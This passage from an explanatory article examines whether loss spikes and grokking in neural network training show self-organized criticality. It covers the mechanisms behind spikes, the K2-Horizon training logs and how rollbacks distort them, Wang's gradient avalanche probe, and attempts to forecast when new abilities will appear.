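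The heavy tail in their model is in the data. Input number i has standard deviation i^(−α), so a larger α concentrates the variation in fewer inputs. With 20,000 inputs, the variation is as concentrated as if about 3,400 inputs contributed equally when α = 0.3, and only three when α = 0.9.

Gradient noise from the batches adds up to a random walk in the weights. If many directions matter about equally, the random movements average out and the loss follows a smooth curve. When a few directions dominate, the loss surges whenever the walk moves far along one of them, and falls again when it drifts back. A smooth curve is no longer mathematically guaranteed once α exceeds 0.5. Ordinary text is right at this boundary, because word frequencies that follow Zipf's law correspond to an α of exactly 0.5.

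In Tian and Paquette's simulations with α = 0.3, raising the learning rate took training straight from converging to diverging, with no spikes. At α = 0.9, spikes appeared at learning rates slightly below the one at which training diverges. The spikes are a tuned effect because someone has to set the learning rate close to that limit. They also didn't measure the distribution of spike sizes, and heavy-tailed data doesn't necessarily produce heavy-tailed spikes.

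Tian and Paquette then trained a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 to provoke spikes. Two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Their ordinary fluctuations matched, but their spikes came at different steps, so a bad batch alone could not have caused the spikes.

The regression model explains only part of what happened in the transformer. The transformer's layers contributed changes to the loss about 20 times larger than the regression model could account for, and some of these changes were lasting jumps where the regression model would produce a temporary spike. Tian and Paquette suggest that interactions between layers, or the changing curvature of a real network, may amplify the noise.

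### Rounding error in the output layer

A third cause is the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The last layer of a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that Adam makes the average score drift during training. With exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between them, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

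Developers usually compute these scores in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger. The gaps are less than 0.01 between 1 and 2, but they are 2 between 256 and 512. In that higher range, two scores that differ by 0.5 often round to the same number, although the difference should make one word about 1.65 times as likely as the other. The model's predictions therefore get coarser as the average score drifts away from zero.

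Chen and colleagues call the resulting failures time-bomb spikes. Two models with 404 million parameters followed nearly the same path for most of training, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered. Models with 28 million parameters failed earliest when the output layer used only bfloat16, later when it used a mixture of formats, and in none of five repeats when it used 32-bit arithmetic. This is good evidence that rounding caused these failures, though Chen and colleagues used small models and unusually high learning rates to provoke them.

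In a time bomb, drift builds up slowly, as sand does in a sandpile, but nothing removes it. The loss therefore doesn't return to its earlier level, and the run can't produce a long enough series of these events to fit a distribution to their sizes.

The paper also covers ordinary spikes that recover quickly. Skipping the batches that set them off only postponed the next spike by a few steps. Adding adjustable parameters to the network's normalization layers, which rescale its signals, greatly reduced these spikes in all five pairs of runs.

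These mechanisms weaken the case for a single power law. They can all act in the same run, and each depends on different settings, so large spikes may have a different cause from small ones. The quantity that builds up also differs between mechanisms (Adam's effective step size in one, the average output score in another), so there may be no single measurement that corresponds to the grains in a sandpile.

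### The sizes of spikes in real training runs

To measure the distribution of spike sizes, researchers need complete logs from large training runs, which companies seldom publish. The best data come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters and releases their training logs.

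To calculate z, the team subtracts the median loss over the preceding 1% of training from each loss value, then divides by the typical size of recent fluctuations. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. If the fluctuations followed a bell curve, z would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps.

This definition gives 977 episodes on the final trajectories, the stretches of training that led to the finished models. The team trained its largest model, the flagship, in two phases on different data. In the table, B means billions of parameters, and erased episodes are those on stretches that the team later discarded.

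| Model | Episodes on final trajectory | Per 100,000 steps | Erased episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 11 | 2 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 20 | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 37 | 106 |
| 32B | 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 40 | 184 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 30 | 38 |

The number of spikes doesn't rise steadily with model size. The 36B model had the fewest, with 30 episodes, while the 3.7B model had 225. Both models saw the same batches at every step with the same learning rate, so the data alone can't determine how many spikes occur. The 36B model's different internal design, which uses only about 4.7 billion of its parameters for each word, may have made it more stable.

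The table does not test finite-size scaling, which would require the sizes of the episodes as well as their number, from models that differ only in scale. The K2 models also differ in learning rate and design.

Half of the spike episodes in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17, but the largest reached about 950. *K2-Horizon* calls the spikes heavy-tailed on this basis. It plots their durations and peak heights but doesn't fit a power law or compare one with a lognormal.

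The median peak of 17 and the maximum of 950 allow a rough check of the distribution's shape. Suppose the 83 peaks on the final trajectory follow one distribution that starts at the detection threshold of 5. An exponential tail with the same median would typically give a largest peak of about 80, so it can't explain a peak of 950. A pure power law with that median would have an exponent of about 1.57 and a typical largest peak of about 12,000. The largest peak would be 950 or less only about 1% of the time. A lognormal could match both the median and the maximum, as could a power law with a cutoff or a higher starting point. The tail is therefore heavy, but its exact form is uncertain, and even a careful fit to 83 events might not determine it.

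Researchers who fit a power law to loss spike sizes should vary the threshold for counting a spike and analyze each model separately, since random-walk noise and pooling data across models can both produce apparent power laws.

The timing of the spikes suggests that high learning rates contribute to them. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell throughout training, 91% of episodes came in the first 40% of the run. In the other models, which kept a constant learning rate, the share was between 43% and 67%. The team's earlier model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), also had a falling learning rate, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. When the flagship later trained at lower learning rates on new data, its final trajectory had only 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, none with a z above 20.

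The runs being compared also differed in other ways, and the team offers the constant learning rate only as a likely reason. If that explanation is right, the developer's schedule controls how often spikes occur, which counts against self-organization. This would also limit forecasting, because spikes from one part of a run would be a poor guide to a later part with a different learning rate.

### How rollbacks distort the record

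When the loss spikes, developers often return to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there. In the flagship run, where the normal loss was about 0.9, an automatic monitor checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. When it found them, it restarted training from the last checkpoint before the spike. This removed spikes that were both long and tall, but left short spikes of any height.

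As a result, 184 of the 267 episodes (69%) in the flagship's first phase, including some of the largest, were on stretches of training that never became part of the finished model. In one of them, the loss rose from 0.9 to about 18. That is a z of roughly 1,400 if normal fluctuations were the same as in an example the team gives from that phase. The largest episode on the final trajectory reached a z of 950.

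Losing the largest events makes a tail look thinner than it is. Suppose sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and engineers erase the largest tenth of events. The usual estimate of the exponent then rises to about 1.67. The fitted law predicts that only two in every 1,000 events will be at least 10,000 times the lower bound, compared with 10 under the true law.

Counting the erased episodes only partly solves the problem, because some are repeats. The flagship run's loss spiked near step 199,540, and the team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the team resumed from another checkpoint more than 40 times. Each repeat counts as a separate episode, so one fault in the network's state can add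 many events to the total.

Other erased episodes are incomplete. In one, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still above normal when the stretch ended, so the episode's full length is unknown. A sound analysis would count each group of repeats once and treat the sizes of interrupted episodes as lower limits, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

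Rollback rules also differ between developers, which makes their records hard to combine. *K2-V2* reports rolling back only wide spikes, because these sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the Ling team at Ant Group, describes a method that leaves out the contributions of computers whose updates look abnormal, which suppresses some spikes before they appear in the log.

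The repeated spikes support one part of the sandpile comparison. Whether a batch starts a spike seems to depend on the state of the network, just as whether a grain starts an avalanche depends on the arrangement of the pile. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of PaLM, an earlier Google language model, started from different checkpoints, replayed the batches that had preceded spikes, and saw no spikes. Going back far enough also let the flagship run pass a place where it had failed repeatedly. This is weak evidence for the comparison, though, because Adam's five-stage cycle also depends on the state of the network.

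### Warning signs

If the risk of a spike depends on the network's state, some measurement of that state might give a warning. *K2-Horizon* tested the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size that developers routinely record. The team estimated how the chance of a spike at each step depended on the gradient norm in the preceding steps, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted.

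The gradient norm gave a clear signal of a spike only in the last ten steps before it. In the flagship's first phase, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Values from 11 to 100 steps before the spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The team suspects that the late rise is already part of the spike.

Even if this signal is real, it would make a poor alarm. The final trajectory had about one spike every 2,500 steps in that phase. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance of a spike to about one in 700, so nearly every alarm at that level would be false.

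*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) reports much better results with a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, a type of task on which networks often grok. The researchers chose alarm thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on 16 others, counting a warning as correct if a spike followed within 500 updates.

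One rule measured roughness, the size of the changes from one update to the next relative to the overall variation in the loss. It raised an alarm when the recent loss became unusually smooth, and caught all 23 spikes. The other rule estimated how many independent quantities were needed to describe the recent course of the loss. It raised an alarm when this number was low, and caught 22. Each rule gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. With 8,000 updates in each test run, that is at most 31 false alarms in total, so a large share of the warnings were correct.

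Simpler measurements did about as well. Two rules, one based on the minimum recent loss and the other on the correlation between successive fluctuations in the size of the weights, each caught all 23 spikes with slightly fewer false alarms. The correlation is similar to the quantity that rises in critical slowing down, but its success is less impressive because the minimum loss worked equally well. With only 23 spikes, a difference of one between rules means little, and a rule that caught them all could still have a true hit rate of about 85%.

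The two papers' results are compatible because they concern different events and measurements. Karlov and Kravatskiy counted a spike only if the loss rose at least tenfold, while the K2 team counted much smaller rises, including one from 0.89 to 1.07. The small transformer also trained on one simple task, while the flagship trained on varied text, which makes its loss noisier. The K2 team tested only the gradient norm as a warning sign, but its logs are public, so other researchers could apply the roughness rule to them. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule would give about 50 false alarms over the 210,000 steps of the first phase. However, thresholds from a small arithmetic task may not transfer to a large language model.

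Knowing the mechanism suggests more specific warning signs. Bai and colleagues track the curvature along the direction of the gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes. For plain gradient descent, if λ_g is this curvature and |g| is the gradient norm, the next update changes the loss by about

−η|g|²(1 − ηλ_g/2).

The loss therefore rises when λ_g exceeds 2/η. This condition identifies spikes well, but only about one update in advance. The largest curvature in any direction gives earlier warning, and in one network it crossed the limit five updates before the spike. But it also gives false alarms. In another network trained with Adam, it was above the limit at 10 points in training, but only seven spikes occurred.

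Noise from random batches makes it harder to predict spikes from curvature. For their 10-million-parameter transformer, Bai and colleagues required the curvature along the gradient to stay high for three updates in a row. This test matched all seven spikes, but the three updates include the one after the moment being tested, so the method confirms a spike more than it predicts one. Measuring curvature also takes a lot of computation in models with much more than 200 million parameters.

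This account may also explain why the gradient norm did so badly on the flagship. Before a spike caused by Adam, gradients first become unusually small in some layers and grow only later. A test for a raised overall norm could miss this, because small gradients in one layer hardly change the total.

Some methods estimate whether spikes are likely but not when they will occur. From a checkpoint of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, Tian and Paquette simulated 1,500 further steps, which took five seconds per layer on an ordinary processor once they had made the necessary measurements. The simulations showed bumps for the settings that produced spikes and were smoother for the normal settings. The bumps moved when the researchers changed the random numbers, so the method can't predict a spike's timing. It could help a developer choose safer settings, although one case study is little evidence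 that it works generally.

Time bombs may be the easiest to foresee. Chen and colleagues found that rounding error in the output layer grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. A developer could monitor this error by occasionally recomputing the scores at higher precision. Chen and colleagues didn't test this as a warning method, but the error grows slowly enough that it should leave time to act.

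### Spikes and capabilities

An accurate spike alarm would save computing time, but it would not forecast capability jumps. The model's predictions get worse during a spike, but the loss usually returns to its previous course afterwards. For example, the flagship's single-step rise from 0.89 to 1.07 did not affect training. Bai and colleagues identify neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic spikes in transformer training, and say that telling them apart is still an open problem. Spike height alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's abilities have changed.

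Abilities can also change sharply without a loss spike. *K2-Horizon* reports that 20,000 steps into a later stage of training, the K2 team's 3.7B model had dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike correspondingly, and by the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. The flagship model had similar but smaller dips on two other tests.

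These drops may not have been real losses of ability. *K2-V2* reports unstable GSM8K scores in the earlier model and attributes them partly to changes in how the model wrote its answers, which the scoring software misread. The plot for the 3.7B model shows the loss only at the tested checkpoints, so a brief spike between them would not appear. Either way, a forecaster who watched the loss curve would have missed the largest changes in test scores.

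Such changes may not be visible in the loss because it is an average over all the text a model reads. If one skill matters for only one word in a thousand, and the loss on those words doubles from 1 to 2, the average loss rises by 0.001. A typical fluctuation on the flagship was about 0.012, so the rise would be too small to distinguish from noise. A sudden gain in the skill would be just as hard to see.

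Small networks that grok are a partial exception, because their loss spikes often occur around the time accuracy on unseen examples improves. For large models, testing the forecasting argument requires comparing abilities before and after spikes, which the released K2 checkpoints would let researchers do. The 36B model is a good candidate, because it had only 30 spikes on its final trajectory and the team released 69 checkpoints from its training.

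## Grokking and the gradient avalanche experiments

Networks that grok are small enough for researchers to train hundreds of times and examine in detail, so an abrupt change is much easier to study in them than in a large model's loss spikes. OpenAI researchers first reported grokking in 2022, in transformers learning modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). In the most direct test of self-organized criticality (SOC) in training, Ping Wang, a physicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran an avalanche model on the gradients of grokking networks before and after the jump. But several other explanations of grokking don't involve avalanches, and they differ in what they would let a forecaster predict.

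### Hidden progress before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples).

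The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by rotating. For a frequency k, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. Wrong answers can come close at one frequency, so the network adds up the scores for five frequencies, and only the correct answer does well at all of them. The loss rose sharply when the researchers removed any of the five from the output, and fell when they removed everything else.

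Knowing the method, they could measure progress towards it. The restricted loss uses only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method works at each point in training. The excluded loss leaves those frequencies out and covers only the training pairs, so it shows how far the network still relies on memory. Together with the size of the weights, these measures divide the run into three stages:

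- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation method took shape, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, a steady pull that shrinks the weights, removed the memorized answers, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell.

The jump therefore followed about 8,000 epochs of gradual progress that did not show up in ordinary test scores. This is encouraging for forecasters, but the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated the restricted loss this way during the run. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general notion of criticality that would predict when the jump will come.

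Like a sandpile, the run builds up slowly and then changes suddenly. But what builds up is the solution itself, and the change happens only once, so there is no series of smaller events from which to estimate its size.

### Competing circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network that has memorized its training data would later switch to a general method. They use "circuit" to mean a part of the network that carries out one computation, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Weight decay favours efficient circuits. Each new training example makes memorizing less efficient, while a general method is equally efficient for any number of examples. The general method is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size. If it is also slower to learn, the network memorizes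 first and groks later.

The researchers confirmed predictions they had made from this account. When they took a network that had grokked and trained it further on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorizing and its test accuracy collapsed, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, the two circuits competed and test accuracy rose only partway, to 83% in one example.

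The account predicts whether a network will grok but not when. It also describes a tuned transition, since the researchers choose the dataset's size and can move the network back across the threshold by using a smaller dataset.

Grokking also depends on which examples the network trains on, not only on how many. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) prevented grokking without changing the number of training examples. They trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. When they split the pairs randomly between the training and test sets, the network grokked. When they instead kept mirror-image pairs, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, in the same set, test accuracy stayed low in all ten repeats.

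A random half of the pairs includes at least one version of about 75% of the distinct sums, while the matched split includes only 50%. The matched training set therefore contains less information with the same number of examples. But coverage alone doesn't determine the threshold either, because Nanda and colleagues' network grokked on a random 30% of the pairs, which covers about 51% of the distinct sums. The network's design and training settings must also matter.

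Tian and colleagues explain grokking using two regions of weight space, one where training loss is low and one where test loss is low. A network groks if it first enters the training region and later drifts into the overlap between the two. As the training data carry more information, the regions align better and the delay between these steps disappears.

### A first-order phase transition

The closest thing to an exact theory of grokking comes from physics. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare grokking to water vapour condensing. In a first-order transition, a system switches between two distinct states, which can coexist for a while, as droplets and vapour do. In a network, the droplets correspond to individual neurons that have picked up a feature of the task while the others still fluctuate around zero.

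For modular addition, the transition depends on a single combination of settings,

u = 2σ_a²P² / (Mσ⁴).

Here P is the number the network divides by, M is the number of neurons, σ² is the strength of the noise in training, and σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights. Halving the noise quadruples u. In a calculated example with P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed state began when σ² fell to about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175. Over that range, the network's error fell by 30%. The researchers also trained sets of 200 networks on a different task, learning a cubic polynomial. The transition became sharper when they scaled up the networks, as the theory predicts.

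In such simple networks, a forecaster could therefore calculate in advance which settings lead to the new state. But the theory describes where training eventually settles, so a forecaster can't use it to predict the epoch at which a particular run will jump. The theory's approximations also leave out the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking.

A first-order transition would make some early-warning signals, such as critical slowing down, unreliable. Both states are stable when the system switches, so recovery from small disturbances need not slow down beforehand. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking instead for a few neurons with unusual weights, the equivalent of the first droplets in condensation.

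### Wang's avalanche probe

Wang's two studies from April 2026 start from a different idea, that gradients become coordinated across the network during grokking. To detect this, Wang borrows a rule from the Olami–Feder–Christensen model of earthquakes, in which an overloaded block passes part of its load to its neighbours. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the gradient for each of the network's N parameters.
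2. Treat each parameter as a site on a random graph. Each site joins the graph by linking to two earlier ones, and sites with many links attract more. The links have nothing to do with the connections in the neural network.
3. Set a threshold at the 90th percentile of the gradients' sizes, ignoring their signs, so that a tenth of the sites start above it.
4. Topple every site above the threshold. It loses 30% of its gradient and shares that amount equally among its neighbours.
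5. Repeat until no site is above the threshold, or for 20 rounds at most. The avalanche size, s, is the total number of topplings.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a site with a gradient of 1.0 has three neighbours. The site falls to 0.7 and each neighbour gains 0.1. A neighbour at 0.75 then rises to 0.85 and topples in the next round.

Wang measures the largest avalanche, s_max, in networks of several sizes at the same stage of training, and fits

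s_max ~ N^D.

This is a form of finite-size scaling. If D is 1, the largest avalanche grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

In one study, networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, learn XOR. This task has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. In the other study, by Wang, transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. They train on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and are tested on the rest. The last column of the table follows from D and the range of sizes.

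| Gradients | D | Topplings per parameter, largest network compared with smallest |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, before the jump | 0.90 | 0.73 times |
| XOR, after the jump | 1.20 | 1.90 times |
| Modular addition, before | 1.12 | 1.41 times |
| Modular addition, after | 0.92 | 0.80 times |
| Random numbers from a bell curve | about 1 | about the same |

Resampling the data gave an uncertainty of about 0.02 for each real value. Leaving out any one network size moved the modular-addition values by at most 0.08, and none crossed 1. The pattern also appeared with a modulus of 47 instead of 59.

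Wang takes a D above 1 as a sign that disturbances spread widely through the gradients and a D below 1 as a sign that they stay confined. On this reading, grokking is a phase transition in which D crosses 1.

### What the exponent measures

A percentile threshold largely explains why D is close to 1. A tenth of the parameters topple in the first round whatever the network's size, so a network ten times as large starts with ten times as many active sites. D differs from 1 only if the number of topplings per parameter changes with size. Wang accepts that a value near 1 is unremarkable, since random gradients produce it too, and treats only the crossing at the time of grokking as evidence.

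The threshold also falls as the gradients shrink, so a tenth of the sites in this probe topple even after learning has almost stopped. In a sandpile with a fixed threshold, by contrast, sites stop toppling when there is too little sand.

Avalanche size can change even if topplings don't spread between sites. With a threshold of 0.8, a site with a gradient of 3.0 topples four times before it drops below the threshold, whether or not its neighbours topple. If a few gradients are much larger than the rest, they add many topplings. D could therefore rise above 1 just because gradients are more uneven in larger networks.

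Wang's main control runs the probe on random numbers from a bell curve. D stayed at about 0.99 on five kinds of graph, including rings and random graphs, which is good evidence that the probe doesn't create large departures from 1 by itself. But these numbers are neither very uneven nor coordinated, so the control can't show which of these properties changes when a network groks.

Shuffling the real gradients among the sites would separate the effect of their sizes from the effect of which parameters have large ones. Wang and Yan-Qi Du applied this control to language models in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, comparing how avalanche duration changed with model size. In one family of models, shuffled gradients gave almost the same result as real ones. In another, gradient sizes alone accounted for about 75% of the difference between real gradients and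 random numbers. The grokking studies don't report a shuffled control, and these results make it the most important one to add.

The topplings would not be part of training even if that control gave a clear result. The experimenter applies the toppling rule to a recorded gradient, along links that don't exist in the network, whereas in a sandpile the rule describes how the pile itself behaves. Wang compares the method to releasing a tracer into a material to learn about its structure. That is a reasonable way to measure how gradients respond to an avalanche model, but SOC is a claim about avalanches that occur in the system itself.

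### Evidence for a critical point

The modular-addition study also reports that avalanche sizes are heavy-tailed and that the curves for six network sizes roughly coincide after rescaling with an exponent of 1.02. This is weaker evidence here than it would be for real avalanches, because the percentile threshold already makes every avalanche grow roughly in proportion to N, so rescaling by N should bring the curves together even without a critical point. Each avalanche size is also a total over all the batches in an epoch, and the sizes are pooled across epochs and runs.

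The XOR study does not establish a power law either. Avalanche sizes in any one network spanned less than 1.5 orders of magnitude, and Wang considers standard power-law fits unreliable over such a narrow range. Wang argues that the proper test in that case is to compare networks of different sizes, but relying on that comparison makes the problem with the threshold more serious.

XOR has only four possible examples, and the network trains and tests on the same four. The network can jump from failing to succeeding, but it can't show delayed success on unseen examples, so the jump isn't grokking in the usual sense. Wang calls this an advantage because it isolates the change in the gradients from the difference between training and test data, and points to modular addition as the standard case of grokking. The argument about grokking therefore depends mostly on the modular-addition result.

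In the modular-addition experiment, the effect is about as large as the disturbance from the probe. Wang's original method trains on the redistributed gradients, which turns the gradient by about 30 degrees on XOR. As a control, Wang trained networks with ordinary gradients and ran the probe on a copy. Around the transition, D differed between the two versions by up to 0.11 on XOR and 0.14 on modular addition. The modular-addition averages are 0.12 above 1 and 0.08 below it, so a shift of 0.14 could move either average across 1.

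Wang takes the small differences as evidence that the probe doesn't cause the crossing. Two facts support this reading. The 0.14 is the largest difference at any moment, while 0.12 and 0.08 are averages, and the fall of 0.20 between the two phases is larger than the probe's effect. Averages from the runs with ordinary gradients would show whether the crossing still occurs in those runs.

The two tasks also cross D = 1 in opposite directions. Wang argues that this rules out an artefact of one task and suggests that both networks are drawn to the same critical state. But the hypothesis is also easier to satisfy if a rise and a fall both count in its favour. Wang proposes that the direction depends on the network's capacity relative to the amount of data. The evidence for the hypothesis would be stronger if researchers could use that ratio to predict the direction for a new task.

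If D = 1 attracted the networks, D should approach 1 and stay there. On XOR, D started 0.10 below 1 and ended further away, 0.20 above it. On modular addition, it ended slightly closer to 1 than it started, but on the opposite side. Wang describes D = 1 as both an attractor and a boundary between two phases, but a system that crosses a boundary need not stay near it. Neither study tests whether a network pushed away from D = 1 returns to it.

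Wang describes the XOR result as a brief critical reorganization. An independent measure of how unevenly the weights are distributed rose by about 25% for some 50 epochs around the jump, then fell back. Passing through a critical point once, on the way from one state to another, is more like an ordinary transition than SOC.

### A warning 100 to 200 epochs ahead

The most interesting claim for forecasting is that D can separate, 100 to 200 epochs in advance, networks that will grok from those that won't. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 for the group that grokked and 1.75 for the group that didn't, a gap much larger than the probe's own effect.

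However, the networks that grokked came from six chosen widths, while those that didn't came from every available width. D is a slope across network sizes, so a different mix of sizes could change it. Wang presents the second group as a broad control, but groups with matching sizes would make a fairer comparison.

Another difficulty is that the modular-addition networks grokked anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000. Grokking at epoch 29 can't be predicted 100 epochs in advance, and by epoch 100 the successful group may have included networks that had already grokked.

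The crossing is visible only in hindsight. Wang measures time relative to each run's grokking epoch, g, as (epoch − g)/g, so every run groks at zero. Without this adjustment, the successful group shows no clear crossing of D = 1. Wang explains that networks of different sizes grok at different epochs, so an average at any one epoch mixes networks from before and after the jump. This is plausible, but someone watching a run doesn't yet know g. On the adjusted scale, D is already about 0.89 at the moment of grokking, so the crossing may come somewhat before the jump.

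D is not defined for a single training run. A developer would have to train several networks of different sizes and compare them at equivalent stages to estimate it, which is hard to do before any of them has grokked.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims like this. A warning sign should provide a forecast for each run, with a known false-alarm rate, and pass a test on new runs after its rules are fixed, including some runs that researchers have deliberately made unable to learn the ability. Wang reports a difference between group values but no hit or false-alarm rates. The unsuccessful networks were also only those that hadn't grokked when training stopped, and some might have done so later.

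### The probe on language models

No group independent of Wang appears to have published a replication. The closest thing to a follow-up is Wang and Du's language-model study, which used two families of models. For Pico-LM (11 million to 570 million parameters), the study used gradients for part of each network at 125 points in training. For Pythia (14 million to 410 million parameters), it used the changes in weights between saved checkpoints.

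After the start of training, D stayed close to 1 in both families, averaging 0.988 for Pico-LM and 0.996 for Pythia. It showed no sharp crossing and did not correlate significantly with how steeply performance improved with model size. Another measure, the number of topplings per parameter and round, tracked performance within each Pico-LM model, but the study compared them at the same points in training, so this is not a forecast. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* explicitly does not claim that language-model training is an SOC system.

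These averages leave out the period in which an abrupt change is known to occur. Howe examined Pythia models for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction was almost absent after 1.07 billion words or word fragments of training and strong after 2.1 billion, which correspond roughly to steps 500 and 1,000. The Pythia averages begin at step 4,000. D did fall from about 1.2 towards 1 during roughly the first thousand steps, but many other things also change early in training. Measuring D at closely spaced checkpoints, with shuffled gradients for comparison, could show whether it changes when induction appears.

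### Other early signs of grokking

Some predictors need only the training loss. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, measured how strongly the loss oscillated over the first 400 steps. In one example, a network reached perfect training accuracy within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to do equally well on unseen sums. Across a grid of learning rates and weight decay values, settings with stronger early oscillations tended to reach high final accuracy. A researcher could therefore stop unpromising runs early.

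The method predicts whether a network will grok, but not when. High learning rates can increase oscillations without producing grokking. The paper's main evidence is the similarity between two maps of the settings, and it doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

Notsawo and colleagues estimated the step at which a network generalizes by fitting it to a·r^(−γ) + b, where r is the share of pairs in the training set and a, b and γ are constants. This power law describes how a delay depends on a setting the researcher chooses and is unrelated to the distribution of avalanche sizes.

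The oscillations may be related to slingshots, which *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak and Littwin, 2022) describes as repeated switches between stable and unstable training. Slingshots occur late in training with algorithms such as Adam and appear as cycles in the size of the last layer's weights. In networks trained without weight decay or similar methods, grokking happened almost only when a slingshot began.

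Slingshots aren't enough to produce grokking, though. When Tian and colleagues kept mirror-image sums together, the networks never grokked but still had slingshots. The frequencies of the rotation method also became slightly more prominent in those networks, so a forecaster relying on either sign would have wrongly predicted grokking.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into action sequences, this quantity rose before accuracy did. The lead time was about 0.149 × t^1.18 for a run that grokked at step t.

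The lead can be very long, up to 97% of the run, but the signal gives little indication of when grokking will happen. With the highest learning rate, the signal appeared at about step 800 and the network grokked at about step 1,700. With the lowest, the signal appeared at about step 3,000 and the network grokked at about step 115,000. The signal's timing changed less than fourfold, while the grokking time changed nearly seventyfold. The formula also can't hold for long runs, because it gives a lead longer than the run once t exceeds about 39,000. Since only one of the 13 runs failed to grok, the experiment can't provide a useful false-alarm rate.

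The total size of the weights is also a popular indicator, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that it usually falls during or after the jump, which is too late for a warning. The paper recommends instead checking whether the network's internal representations of different answers have begun to separate.

Howe tested several kinds of indicator on 466 grokking runs. On handwritten digits, a combination of measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, in runs not used to choose its settings. The combination failed when Howe changed the training method in ways that broke the link between weight size and grokking. A simpler measure of the network's internal representations still worked, but was more prone to false alarms on other data.

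On modular arithmetic, no method gave useful warnings while keeping false alarms to 5%. Some networks had developed the right internal structure but couldn't generalize, and they showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to grok. This result is especially relevant to Wang's claim, which concerns the same kind of task and has not been tested this way.

Howe had more success forecasting induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in small language models. Before a model develops this ability, one of its parts learns to look at the preceding word. In 30 models that differed only in their random starting points, this part formed a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run, before induction appeared. Forecasts with a range of 300 steps were correct for all 15 models set aside for testing. The training loss ranked the models equally well by when induction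 would appear, but gave only about 50 steps' notice.

The warning time varied with learning rate and batch size, but the part consistently formed about 84% of the way to the appearance of induction. A rule based on that proportion also worked for all five models at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

Even so, one precursor was not always enough. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the preceding word was useful in itself, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The precursor appeared in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the forecast also required an early improvement in the models' ability to copy sequences. These forecasts depend on knowing which part of a network must form first, and Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

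## Emergent abilities: why skills appear abruptly as models grow

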